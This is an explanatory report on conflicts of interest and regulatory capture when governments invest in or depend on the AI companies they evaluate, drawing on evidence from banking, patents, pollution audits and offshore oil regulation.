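# Regulator Co-investment and Conflicts of Interest in Government–Industry AI Evaluation

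## How a regulator comes to share an interest with the firms it oversees

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology writes the country's AI rules and also runs the programme that subsidises computing power for AI companies. In 2026 the Indian government was on course to take a 1 to 2% stake in one of those companies, the start-up Sarvam, in exchange for subsidising 40% of the cost of using Nvidia's AI chips for six months. The stake would make the state a rule-maker, subsidy provider, customer and shareholder at once, an objection raised in the Indian Express opinion article *The Indian government should not invest in AI companies*.

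Other governments have formed similar ties with the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). These governments want to know what a model can do before its release, and the companies have the models, the computers and many of the experts. Some governments also want a share of the profits. Regulators of oil, medicines and aircraft made comparable arrangements decades ago, so there is a record to learn from.

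### Four terms

In a co-investment, a public body and a firm it oversees both contribute money, staff, equipment or guarantees and share the result. Anyone with the contract can see this arrangement, and it does not imply wrongdoing.

An institutional conflict of interest is a conflict between an organisation's duty and its own financial or political stake. The idea has received the most attention in medicine, notably in the Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), which defines a conflict by the risk of undue influence on a decision, whether or not bias or misconduct follows. A university that owns shares in a drug company and runs the company's trials therefore has a conflict from the start, even if the results turn out to be unbiased.

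Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than a conflict of interest. It means that an industry's influence has steered regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) requires that this happen consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself", as quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) applies a similar test to AI, requiring that industry influence produce an outcome against the public interest. Bad policy that no company sought is therefore not capture. By the same logic, a government that goes easy on a company because it owns a stake in that company has a conflict of interest, but it has not been captured unless the company worked for that result.

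A dual mandate is a legal duty for one agency to both regulate an industry and promote it or earn money from it. The legislature creates the conflict of interest when it writes the law, even if no company has offered anything.

The difference between a conflict of interest and capture matters because capture is much harder to prove, whereas establishing a conflict requires only the duty and the stake. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. Capture is also hard to prove because the public interest is hard to define. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket looking to the statutes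 that Congress has passed, but this helps less in AI, where much rests on voluntary agreements. When Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most of them did not think that companies had captured US policy at that point, though many worried about the industry's influence.

### How each tie could bias a decision

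Ownership is the most obvious way a regulator comes to share a firm's interests. A government that holds shares in a company loses money when its regulator lowers the company's value and gains when a rule hurts the company's rivals, so the stake can make an agency lenient with that company and harsh with its competitors. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The figure in the headline comes from a Cato count. A claim on revenue has a similar effect. A US licensing rule of January 2026 requires a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China to go to the government, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The Treasury therefore loses money each time officials block one of these sales on security grounds.

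Funding ties arise when an agency gets part of its budget from industry, often through user fees, which regulated firms pay to fund the regulator's work. The danger is less bribery than dependence on the firms' money to balance the budget. The Institute of Medicine recounts that in 2006 the American Academy of Family Physicians, a professional society, considered giving up drug-company money, which then made up about $34 million of its $80 million budget. The academy concluded that it could not, because members would have had to pay about $600 more a year, for a total of about $1,000, to keep the same services. The academy regulates no one, but an agency that depends on fees faces the same problem when it considers a decision that the firms paying them will dislike. Another medical society, the Society for General Internal Medicine, limited its dependence by capping funding from health-care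 companies at 10% of its operating budget in total and 5% from any one company.

Staff ties include secondments, the revolving door (the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it oversees) and delegated certification, in which a company's own employees carry out approvals on the regulator's behalf. Wei and colleagues distinguish two ways such contact can influence officials. Those who hope for a job in the industry have an incentive to please it, while those who share its background, friends and sense of who counts as an expert may need no incentive because the company's view already seems like common sense to them. Neither effect is easy to observe from outside. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. They consider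 capture plausible in that case but warn that the evidence falls far short of proof.

When a government shares a company's risk, it loses if the company fails. It can take on that risk through a loan guarantee or a public–private partnership, a long-term contract in which a private party finances or runs a public project and splits its risks with the state. The risk sharing can also be implicit. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, argued that a government may keep a failing company alive because it does not want to write off its stake. The loss can be political as well as financial. Mukunda recalls in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers* that the US Energy Department backed both Tesla and the solar-cell maker Solyndra. Solyndra failed, and opponents used the failure as a major line of attack against President Obama in the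 2012 election, while Tesla's success earned him little credit. Officials who have vouched for a company in this way have a reason to delay finding that it is in trouble.

Dependence on access can bias an agency without any money changing hands. Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model's capabilities and safeguards before public release, requires a model that only its developer has. In the United States, much of this testing falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a small body in the Commerce Department until recently called CAISI ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). NIST says leading companies take part "on a voluntary basis", so a company can leave, or hand over its next model later and with less help. Evaluators know this when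 they decide how bluntly to word a finding and whether to publish it.

### Why conflict-of-interest law usually stops at the official

US federal conflict-of-interest law applies to individuals. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* describes the concern as a government matter that could affect the finances of an official, their spouse or their minor children. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, for example, promotes data centres on federal land and holds between $18.1 million and $64.4 million in AI companies, according to an advocacy group's analysis that the investigative newsroom ProPublica published. His department says he has met his ethics obligations, and ethics specialists told ProPublica that his holdings appear acceptable under the criminal statute, which sets a high burden of proof. Under separate ethics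 rules, which carry no criminal penalty, officials are supposed to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Richard Painter, formerly President George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, said he would have insisted that Burgum stay out of such decisions.

Conflict-of-interest rules for individual officials don't carry over easily to a stake that the government itself holds. Those rules protect the public interest from private interests, and money that flows to the Treasury already looks like a public interest. The usual remedies also fail. If one official steps aside, the colleague who decides instead still works for the same shareholder. The Institute of Medicine noticed this problem in universities and hospitals, where someone more senior and fairly independent can review a professor's conflict, but the senior people's own reputations depend on the institution's finances when the conflict is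 the institution's. Often no single office has a full list of the institution's holdings, and CBS News found it similarly unclear how the federal government will track its growing portfolio.

Health research in the United States had the same gap for years. The Public Health Service's 1995 conflict rules deliberately left institutions out. In a later survey by the Association of American Medical Colleges, only 38% of responding institutions had a policy on their own financial interests, although another 37% were drafting one. In 2008, the association and a partner body proposed that institutions separate the people who make research decisions from those who make financial ones, and that an institution with a conflict should by default not run a study on human subjects unless it can show a compelling reason. A government could copy both ideas. It could keep its shares in a fund that the regulator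 does not control, though ministers would still oversee both the fund and the regulator.

### Who tests, who decides and who profits

Four roles are easy to confuse in AI. An evaluator measures what a model can do. A regulator can require changes or forbid a release. A promoter helps the industry grow and win markets. An owner gains when its company's value rises. One body may fill several of these roles, or different parts of one government may fill them.

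CAISI evaluates the AI industry and, to some extent, promotes it. According to NIST, its tasks include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, serving as the industry's primary point of contact in government, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This resembles a dual mandate to promote and police an industry, but without the power to police, since no task on the list lets CAISI stop a release. Most AI testing institutes lack that power.

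The conflict of interest often lies above the agency that does the testing. CAISSI owns no shares in the developers it tests, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the bureau that issued the chip-licensing rule. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, and by July it was reportedly discussing a 5% government stake in the company (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. If so, there is now less separation between the people who test the models and the people who might one day own part of a developer. An ethics review of CAISSI alone would reveal little of this.

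### A decision rule, for illustration

A small calculation shows how a modest stake could change a decision. The numbers are invented and describe no real company. Suppose that an agency can delay a model's release. Without the delay there is a probability p of an accident that does damage D to society, and the delay removes that risk. Delay also has a social cost C, such as benefits that arrive late. A disinterested agency acts when the expected harm averted exceeds the cost:

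pD > C

Now give the agency, or the government above it, a share s of the company. Let w be the weight that the agency gives to its own finances: at w = 0 it ignores them, and at w = 1 a dollar on its own books counts as much as a dollar of harm to the public. Acting takes V off the company's value for certain. Not acting exposes the company to a loss of L with probability p. The agency's holding therefore loses sV if it acts and, on average, spL if it does not. The difference, multiplied by w, joins the cost side:

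pD > C + ws(V − pL)

If p = 2%, D = $60 billion, C = $1 billion, s = 5%, w = 1, V = $10 billion and L = $40 billion, the expected harm averted is 2% of $60 billion, or $1.2 billion. That exceeds the $1 billion cost, so a disinterested agency delays the release. For the part-owner, V − pL is $10 billion − $0.8 billion = $9.2 billion, and 5% of that is $0.46 billion. This raises the threshold to $1.46 billion, so the agency no longer delays the release. With these numbers, any stake above about 2.2% changes the decision.

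The effect of the stake reverses when pL exceeds V. An agency with a stake then has more to lose from an accident than from a delay, so it acts sooner than a disinterested agency would. If the delay cost the company only $0.5 billion, the threshold would fall to $985 million. But with V and L as in the main example, the reversal requires an accident probability above 25%, at which point the expected harm is over $15 billion and either agency would act anyway. The stake leads to worse decisions when accidents are unlikely but very destructive, because the company's loss from delay is certain, while its expected loss from an accident is small when p is small.

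Setting w = 1 is good accounting only if C leaves out the company's losses. A defender of state ownership could argue for it on the grounds that the Treasury's money is the public's money, but if C already includes those losses, the agency counts its share twice. A better objection is that the US government taxes corporate profits at 21%, a larger claim than any 5% stake, and this does not seem to stop regulators from acting. Probably w is close to zero for tax revenue, which comes from every company and which few officials link to a particular decision. Shares in a named company are different. Mukunda observes that of the government's roles as regulator, gatekeeper and shareholder, only the last is one that anyone with a phone could check daily. How large w is in practice has to be measured and cannot be derived from the formula.

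Under the formula, an evaluator without blocking power can still influence the decision through its estimate of p. Ownership raises the threshold, while dependence on access is more likely to affect that estimate. If the testers choose gentler tests and report 1.6% instead of 2%, the expected harm falls to $0.96 billion, and even a minister with no stake allows the release.

### The case for sharing

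Governments have good reasons to accept some of these ties. Wei and colleagues, though concerned about capture, call some industry participation inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and insight into what companies are doing, both of which are scarce in AI. Early access is even more valuable to a tester. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment evaluations and related research. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI, the NIST centre responsible, had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. An agency without such ties would have first seen those models when they were released, too late for any problems to be fixed beforehand.

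Sharing also saves public money. CAISSI is allocated $10 million a year, according to ABC News, and with that budget it cannot build everything a large developer could lend it. The Institute of Medicine accepted a similar argument for universities, where company gifts pay for professorships and research buildings that serve the universities' core mission.

These benefits justify some ties between government and industry more than others. A government gets expertise and early access through agreements and people, not by holding shares. The argument for ownership is that the public should share in the profits from AI, which is unrelated to better testing. A legislature could also secure access by requiring developers to submit their models. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access to the next model, but they might get less of the informal help that companies give to a partner.

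## What studies of regulatory capture have measured

Researchers have tried to measure how much shared interests influence regulators and auditors in telecommunications, banking, patents and pollution control. Nobody can observe the decision an agency would have made without its ties to industry, so the best studies use a close comparison, such as the same bank under a different examiner or the same auditor paid by someone else. Researchers studying AI are at an earlier stage and have mostly catalogued how companies try to influence policy.

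### Theories of capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek and obtain regulation for their own benefit. An established industry is easier to organise than its customers, each of whom loses only a little, so it can persuade the state to keep out new competitors and hold prices up. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators who speak of capture in AI still mean this version, in which the largest developers would welcome licences that smaller rivals struggle to obtain. Researchers now also count overly weak rules as capture.

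Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modelled the bargain that an agency and a firm might strike. In simplified form, a legislature relies on an agency because the agency can find out things about the firm, such as its true costs, that the legislature cannot. Suppose the agency learns something that would lead the legislature to cut the firm's profits by R. The firm would pay up to R for silence. It usually cannot hand over cash, so it offers favours such as a later job, and each dollar it spends is worth only k dollars to the officials, where k is less than 1. If the legislature rewards the agency with s for reporting what it found, the agency reports when

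s ≥ kR

The legislature can raise the reward, or it can lower k by restricting gifts and later jobs. Laffont and Tirole emphasised lowering R by writing rules under which the firm gains less from the agency's silence. An AI tester with an unpublished finding about a model is in a position similar to the agency's, and R is large if the finding could delay a release.

Regulators who share a background and friends with people in an industry can be influenced by them without any bargain. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture, and it is harder to study than a job offer because it leaves no record.

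Carpenter and Moss add a demanding test to their definition of capture. The analyst must state the public interest in a way that evidence could overturn, then show that the industry deliberately caused much of any departure from it. Most of the studies below meet only part of this test. They show whether a tie to industry changes decisions, which is enough to establish that a conflict of interest does harm, but they rarely show that a company planned the change.

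### When the government is the owner

A new telephone company must usually pay the former national monopoly to complete its customers' calls. The regulator controls this interconnection charge, and a high charge favours the former monopoly. Edwards and Waverman (2006) compared the charges across European Union countries, where some governments had kept shares in the former monopoly and others had sold them. Charges were higher under public ownership, but the effect was weaker where the law gave the regulator more independence from the government. This is some evidence for separating the regulator from the shareholder, although countries that set up independent regulators may also favour competition for other reasons.

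Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities under the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. The public facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them when they did. A conflict of interest is only one possible explanation. A fine on a town's water utility falls on the residents the law is meant to protect, and a regulator can hardly close the utility. Public managers can also take their complaints to politicians more easily than most companies can.

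Both studies therefore suggest leniency, but neither assigned ownership at random. They also concern former monopolies and facilities that governments own outright, so they offer little guidance on how a regulator would behave if its government held 5% of an AI company.

### Bank examiners and the local economy

State-chartered banks in the United States answer to a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) or the Federal Reserve. Since a 1994 law, the state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many of these banks on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and use the same rating system, CAMELS, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Because they alternate on a fixed schedule, a bank's condition cannot explain why one examiner is harsher than the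 other.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered state banks from 1996 to 2010 with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better. Co-author Amit Seru told the newspaper that the results also held when the researchers added banks with worse ratings.

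Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. The difference was largest in the score for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital under federal examiners, which suggests that the tougher ratings forced them to deal with problems. Some banks appeared to improve their reported figures as a federal examination approached, so the true difference between the examiners is probably larger than measured.

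State examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment explained more of their leniency than any other factor the authors tested. Shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed. The authors found no support for the revolving door as a cause. Their earlier draft, Agarwal and colleagues (2012), had named capture by industry as a partial explanation, so anyone who had read only that draft would have counted the study as evidence of capture.

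A state examiner who worries about local jobs may be lenient with a bank that has never asked for a favour. This resembles a dual mandate more than capture, even though no law requires the examiner to promote the local economy. A government that counts on AI companies for growth could give its testers the same reason to be lenient, whether or not it owns shares in those companies.

States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures and more banks that could not repay federal rescue money after the 2008 financial crisis. These comparisons between states are weaker evidence than the rotation, since a poor local economy could produce both lenient examiners and failing banks. But *Inconsistent Regulators* also found that a bank was more likely to fail later if its state ratings had been unusually generous compared with its federal ones. The paper's 2013 draft states that inconsistent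 supervision makes regulation less effective, while the published abstract says only that it "may" do so.

Before the 1994 law, both supervisors examined the banks in every period. Supervision became more lenient once they began to alternate, which suggests that a lenient examiner does less damage when a stricter one is always present. The same may be true when a government tests AI models jointly with outside evaluators.

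### Officials who leave for industry

Patent examiners are unusually useful for studying the revolving door because each one makes many separate decisions about identifiable firms. The US Patent and Trademark Office sends each application to a small specialist group, which assigns it to an examiner roughly at random. The examiner's name and the name of the law firm handling the application both appear on the cover sheet of their correspondence, so each side knows who the other is. Supervisors have to review junior examiners' decisions but mostly approve them.

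Many patent examiners later join the law firms that file patent applications. After two years at the agency, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 with incentive pay, while a newly qualified patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Their working paper, revised in 2024, compares how the same examiner treats different firms, so neither examiners who are generous to everyone nor firms that file unusually good applications distort the result.

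Patent examiners who later left for a law firm granted patents to that firm at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than to other firms, a relative increase of about 13 to 18%. Later patents cited these patents 21 to 27% less often. Citations are a common measure of patent quality, so it is unlikely that the future employers had simply submitted better inventions.

Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners approved more applications from their future employers simply because they liked those firms, rather than to earn a favour. Reasoning that people looking for work usually have a location in mind, they examined firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal area as the firm that did. Examiners granted these firms about 5 percentage points more patents, compared with 8.5 for the actual employer under similar controls. The leniency was also stronger in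 years when law firms were hiring many examiners and weaker in recessions. Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the agency showed no such pattern. A personal liking for one firm would not easily explain all of these results.

Leniency of this kind does not require an explicit deal, since an examiner may just avoid annoying a likely employer. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms in general, but the authors do not treat that as proof of capture. They also do not recommend banning such moves, because the prospect of a better job may attract talented people to the agency and make them work harder while they are there.

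Many lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, later represent the companies they used to investigate. Chicago Booth reported that the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 notices over five years from former SEC staff who intended to represent outside clients before the agency. More than half came from people who had worked in enforcement. Yet according to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary, deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) found that law firms defending companies against the SEC tend to hire its harsher prosecutors. The finding concerns prosecutors' overall records and does not show how they treated companies their future employers were defending.

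The jobs may explain the difference. An SEC lawyer who wins hard cases shows potential employers the skill they need, and a tough SEC also creates more work for defence lawyers. A patent examiner who rejects an application shows some skill too, but the rejection immediately hurts the firm and its client. If this is right, the effect of the revolving door depends on whether the next employer gains more from a tough official or a lenient one. An AI evaluator who hopes to join a developer's safety team could benefit from a reputation for finding serious flaws, but might still be reluctant to delay that developer's product.

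The effect seems smaller among private evaluators. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research on credit-rating analysts who later joined companies they had rated. Those analysts had given their future employers higher ratings, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The effect of payment at a public agency is hard to isolate because fees often arrive alongside other reforms, as US drug fees did with review deadlines. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer by changing how private pollution auditors got work and were paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

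Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution had needed an annual audit by a certified firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. The regulator still thought the reports too unreliable to use. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had never taken.

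The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, so the factory could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings. These back-checks usually came within a couple of weeks of the audit.
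4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, divided it by the standard deviation of the back-check readings to make pollutants comparable, and averaged the results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly scored zero.

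Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The auditors had also placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. This difference suggests false reporting, because the back-checks would also have clustered there if the regulator had set a limit that factories could just meet, or if factories had cleaned up only as far as the law required. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

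Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when working under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

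Factories under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of the other factories. This estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the few most extreme readings are given less weight. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator ordered closures or cut off utilities, or threatened to, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

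The researchers cannot say how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced most of them together. Accuracy pay seems to have had its own effect, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but this comparison was not randomized. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without back-checks would give a dishonest auditor more money for the same work, while back-checks alone would leave auditors wanting to please the factory that might hire them again. Over a longer period, auditors and back-checkers might have begun to collude.

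For AI, the trial is strong evidence that how evaluators are chosen and paid can change what they report, but the parallel is imperfect. An engineer can repeat a smoke measurement with standard equipment, while evaluators still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so a back-check could repeat the flaws of the original test. The factories changed their behaviour because a regulator could shut them down. Where an AI testing body cannot stop a release, more honest reports may have less effect on what developers do.

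### What researchers have measured in AI

No study of AI policy has a design comparable to the bank rotation or the Gujarat trial. Wei and colleagues instead listed 15 ways companies could influence policymakers and asked experts which mattered most in the United States. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which includes steering debate towards some risks and away from others. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Most of the experts feared that companies would secure weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed Stigler's concern, the use of regulation to affect competition.

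These counts show what experts considered important, which may differ from what companies do most or what works best. The interviewer showed the experts a list of mechanisms before asking about them, which may have prompted some answers. Other evidence in the paper measures effort, such as the finding that industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That figure does not measure how many officials changed their minds.

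Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a longer list of 27 mechanisms and looked for them in 100 news articles. They chose 25 from a collection that researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. To find these, the team narrowed more than 24,000 search results by title and relevance, then drew a sample. Two people read each article separately and noted which mechanisms it described.

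The researchers counted 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and what the paper calls "elusion of law", such as ignoring privacy rules or interpreting them in a self-serving way. They also found 10 cases of the revolving door: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument the researchers classed as a justification for capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

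The totals depend heavily on the choice of articles and on the readers' judgement. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled most differences afterwards and dropped claims they could not agree on. The categories are also broader than capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. For example, a company that breaks a privacy law harms the public without necessarily influencing the regulator.

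Neither paper shows that industry influence changed a policy outcome. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act, including a broad exemption for open-source models, but the paper does not trace how far those attempts altered the law. Birhane and colleagues call corporate capture an emergency but acknowledge that their results cannot establish a link between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes. Their closest evidence is a complaint that drafters weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI at each stage, until its human-rights protections became optional. Industry took part in the drafting, but its participation does not show how much of the change it caused.

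Shared ownership gets little attention in either study. In early 2024, none of Wei and colleagues' experts thought companies were trying to capture policy through the structure of government agencies, the category in which the authors place dual mandates. Birhane and colleagues list ownership as a mechanism but define it as a stake held by public officials, which excludes shares owned by the government itself.

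## Oil royalties, drug review fees and agencies with income from industry

Two US agencies spent decades collecting money from the industries they oversaw. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of what they produced and inspected their rigs, until the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold, has charged drug companies for its reviews since 1992. Critics have accused both agencies of leniency and blamed the money. However, oil companies paid for their leases and then for every barrel they produced, so more drilling meant more revenue, whereas drug companies pay for a review even if the FDA rejects their drug.

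### A landlord that inspected the rigs

The Interior Department created MMS in 1982, after a government commission found that the US Geological Survey could not manage the collection of oil and gas royalties. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* that royalty collection had been buried at the Survey and that the department buried it again, together with inspections, in MMS. The department also created the agency during a push for more drilling. According to *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, Interior Secretary James Watt wanted to expand domestic production, and the Reagan administration turned to the deep waters of the Gulf of Mexico when states on the other two coasts resisted.

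Companies typically owed the government one-eighth or one-sixth of what they produced, plus rent and an upfront bonus for each lease. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General (2009) reported that collections rose from $11.4 billion in fiscal 2007 to more than $24 billion in 2008, mainly because winning bidders paid $10.1 billion in bonuses. MMS distributed this money and did not keep it for its own budget. The financial stake therefore belonged to the government as a whole, and an inspector who shut down a rig did not risk his own salary.

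### Taking royalties in oil

Most companies had traditionally paid royalties in cash. If a lease with a one-sixth royalty produces 600,000 barrels, the government's share is 100,000 barrels. Under a cash royalty, the company pays what it calculates those barrels were worth, and government auditors may dispute the price. Under a royalty-in-kind arrangement, the company hands over the barrels and the government sells them. Officials then need to check only that they received the right volume and that the buyer paid.

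The oil industry had long favoured payment in kind, partly because it meant fewer audits. MMS tried it in pilot projects from the mid-1990s and made the programme fully operational in 2004. About 50 people ran it from a Colorado office that MMS modelled on an oil company. In fiscal 2007 they sold about $1.7 billion of oil on the open market and sent another $306 million worth to the country's emergency reserve. A 2005 law required the programme to bring in at least as much as cash royalties would have, but not to maximise its revenue as an oil company would.

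The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Minerals Management Service Royalty-in-Kind Oil Sales Process* (2008) reviewed 718 packages of oil that companies had won at auction between 2001 and 2006. The Minerals Management Service had changed the terms of 121 packages after awarding them, and only 3 of those changes favoured the government. The evaluators put the value of the other 118 at roughly $4.4 million, without an in-depth analysis. This is a small amount for a programme with billions in sales, but random error would hardly produce such a one-sided result.

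Some of the other failings were ordinary bad administration. Staff kept bids and the government's minimum acceptable prices in files without passwords on a shared drive. They let companies revise bids after the deadline, sometimes on the day of the award. When two companies tied for one package in January 2008, the office gave it to the one that would otherwise have won nothing in that sale, without asking either to offer more. The general contract terms came from industry documents, and the office took no action when government lawyers warned that the terms favoured industry. By the time of the evaluation, MMS had replaced the programme's manager and largely corrected the practice of changing contracts after the award.

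### Gifts, parties and a consulting contract

Inspector General Earl Devaney drew far more attention in September 2008 with three investigations of misconduct. He reported in *OIG Investigations of MMS Employees* that nearly a third of the royalty-in-kind staff had socialised with oil and gas companies and accepted gifts from them between 2002 and 2006. Two of the oil marketers had done so on at least 135 occasions. Some staff used illegal drugs, and some had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The office had also explored a formal exemption from federal ethics rules, on the theory that people doing a private-sector job should be able to act like the private sector. Its staff reported to an executive about 1,500 miles away in Washington, bypassing a supervisor in Denver whom Devaney considered honest.

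One of the three investigations concerned favouritism among friends at MMS and had little to do with oil companies. A senior executive helped create a consulting contract for her special assistant, who drafted the work description before he retired and then won the contract. A third executive joined the assistant's firm less than six months after leaving the agency. The special assistant pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, while the Justice Department declined to prosecute two other former employees. This conduct would reflect badly on MMS even if the agency had no regulatory role.

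Devaney (2008), in *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney*, told Congress that most of the royalty-in-kind staff had taken no part in the misconduct and that it did not implicate the whole Minerals Management Service (MMS). His office later described its evaluation of the oil sales as far more substantive than the investigations that made the headlines. An MMS employee had raised the original allegations, and the agency's director had asked for the inquiry in 2006. In November 2008, *MMS Director Announces Personnel Actions Against Employees Involved in RIK Investigation* (Minerals Management Service, 2008) listed penalties ranging from a warning letter to dismissal.

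The scandal is poor evidence that a desire for revenue corrupted the agency. Officials trying to maximise oil revenue would have bargained hard with the buyers, but these officials gave money away. Their behaviour looks more like what Kwak called cultural capture.

### The Deepwater Horizon spill

In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months, the largest offshore spill in US history. Reporters soon found signs that MMS had approved BP's work with little scrutiny. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) described a spill response plan that MMS had accepted even though it listed walruses among the Gulf's marine mammals and did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout.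 Six years before the explosion, a consultant had told the agency that the device meant to seal a well in an emergency might fail in deep water, but MMS had required no changes.

President Obama appointed a commission to find the causes. The commission blamed regulators who "failed to keep pace with the industrial expansion and new technology", often because the industry resisted closer oversight, according to a passage of its report quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The commission also traced the weak federal rules to the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both lobbies for the industry and writes many of its technical standards. The API tended to set standards that almost every operator could already meet. The Interior Department relied on these standards for its own rules, so their weaknesses "undermined the entire federal regulatory system", according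 to the report, as quoted by the campaign group Oil Change International.

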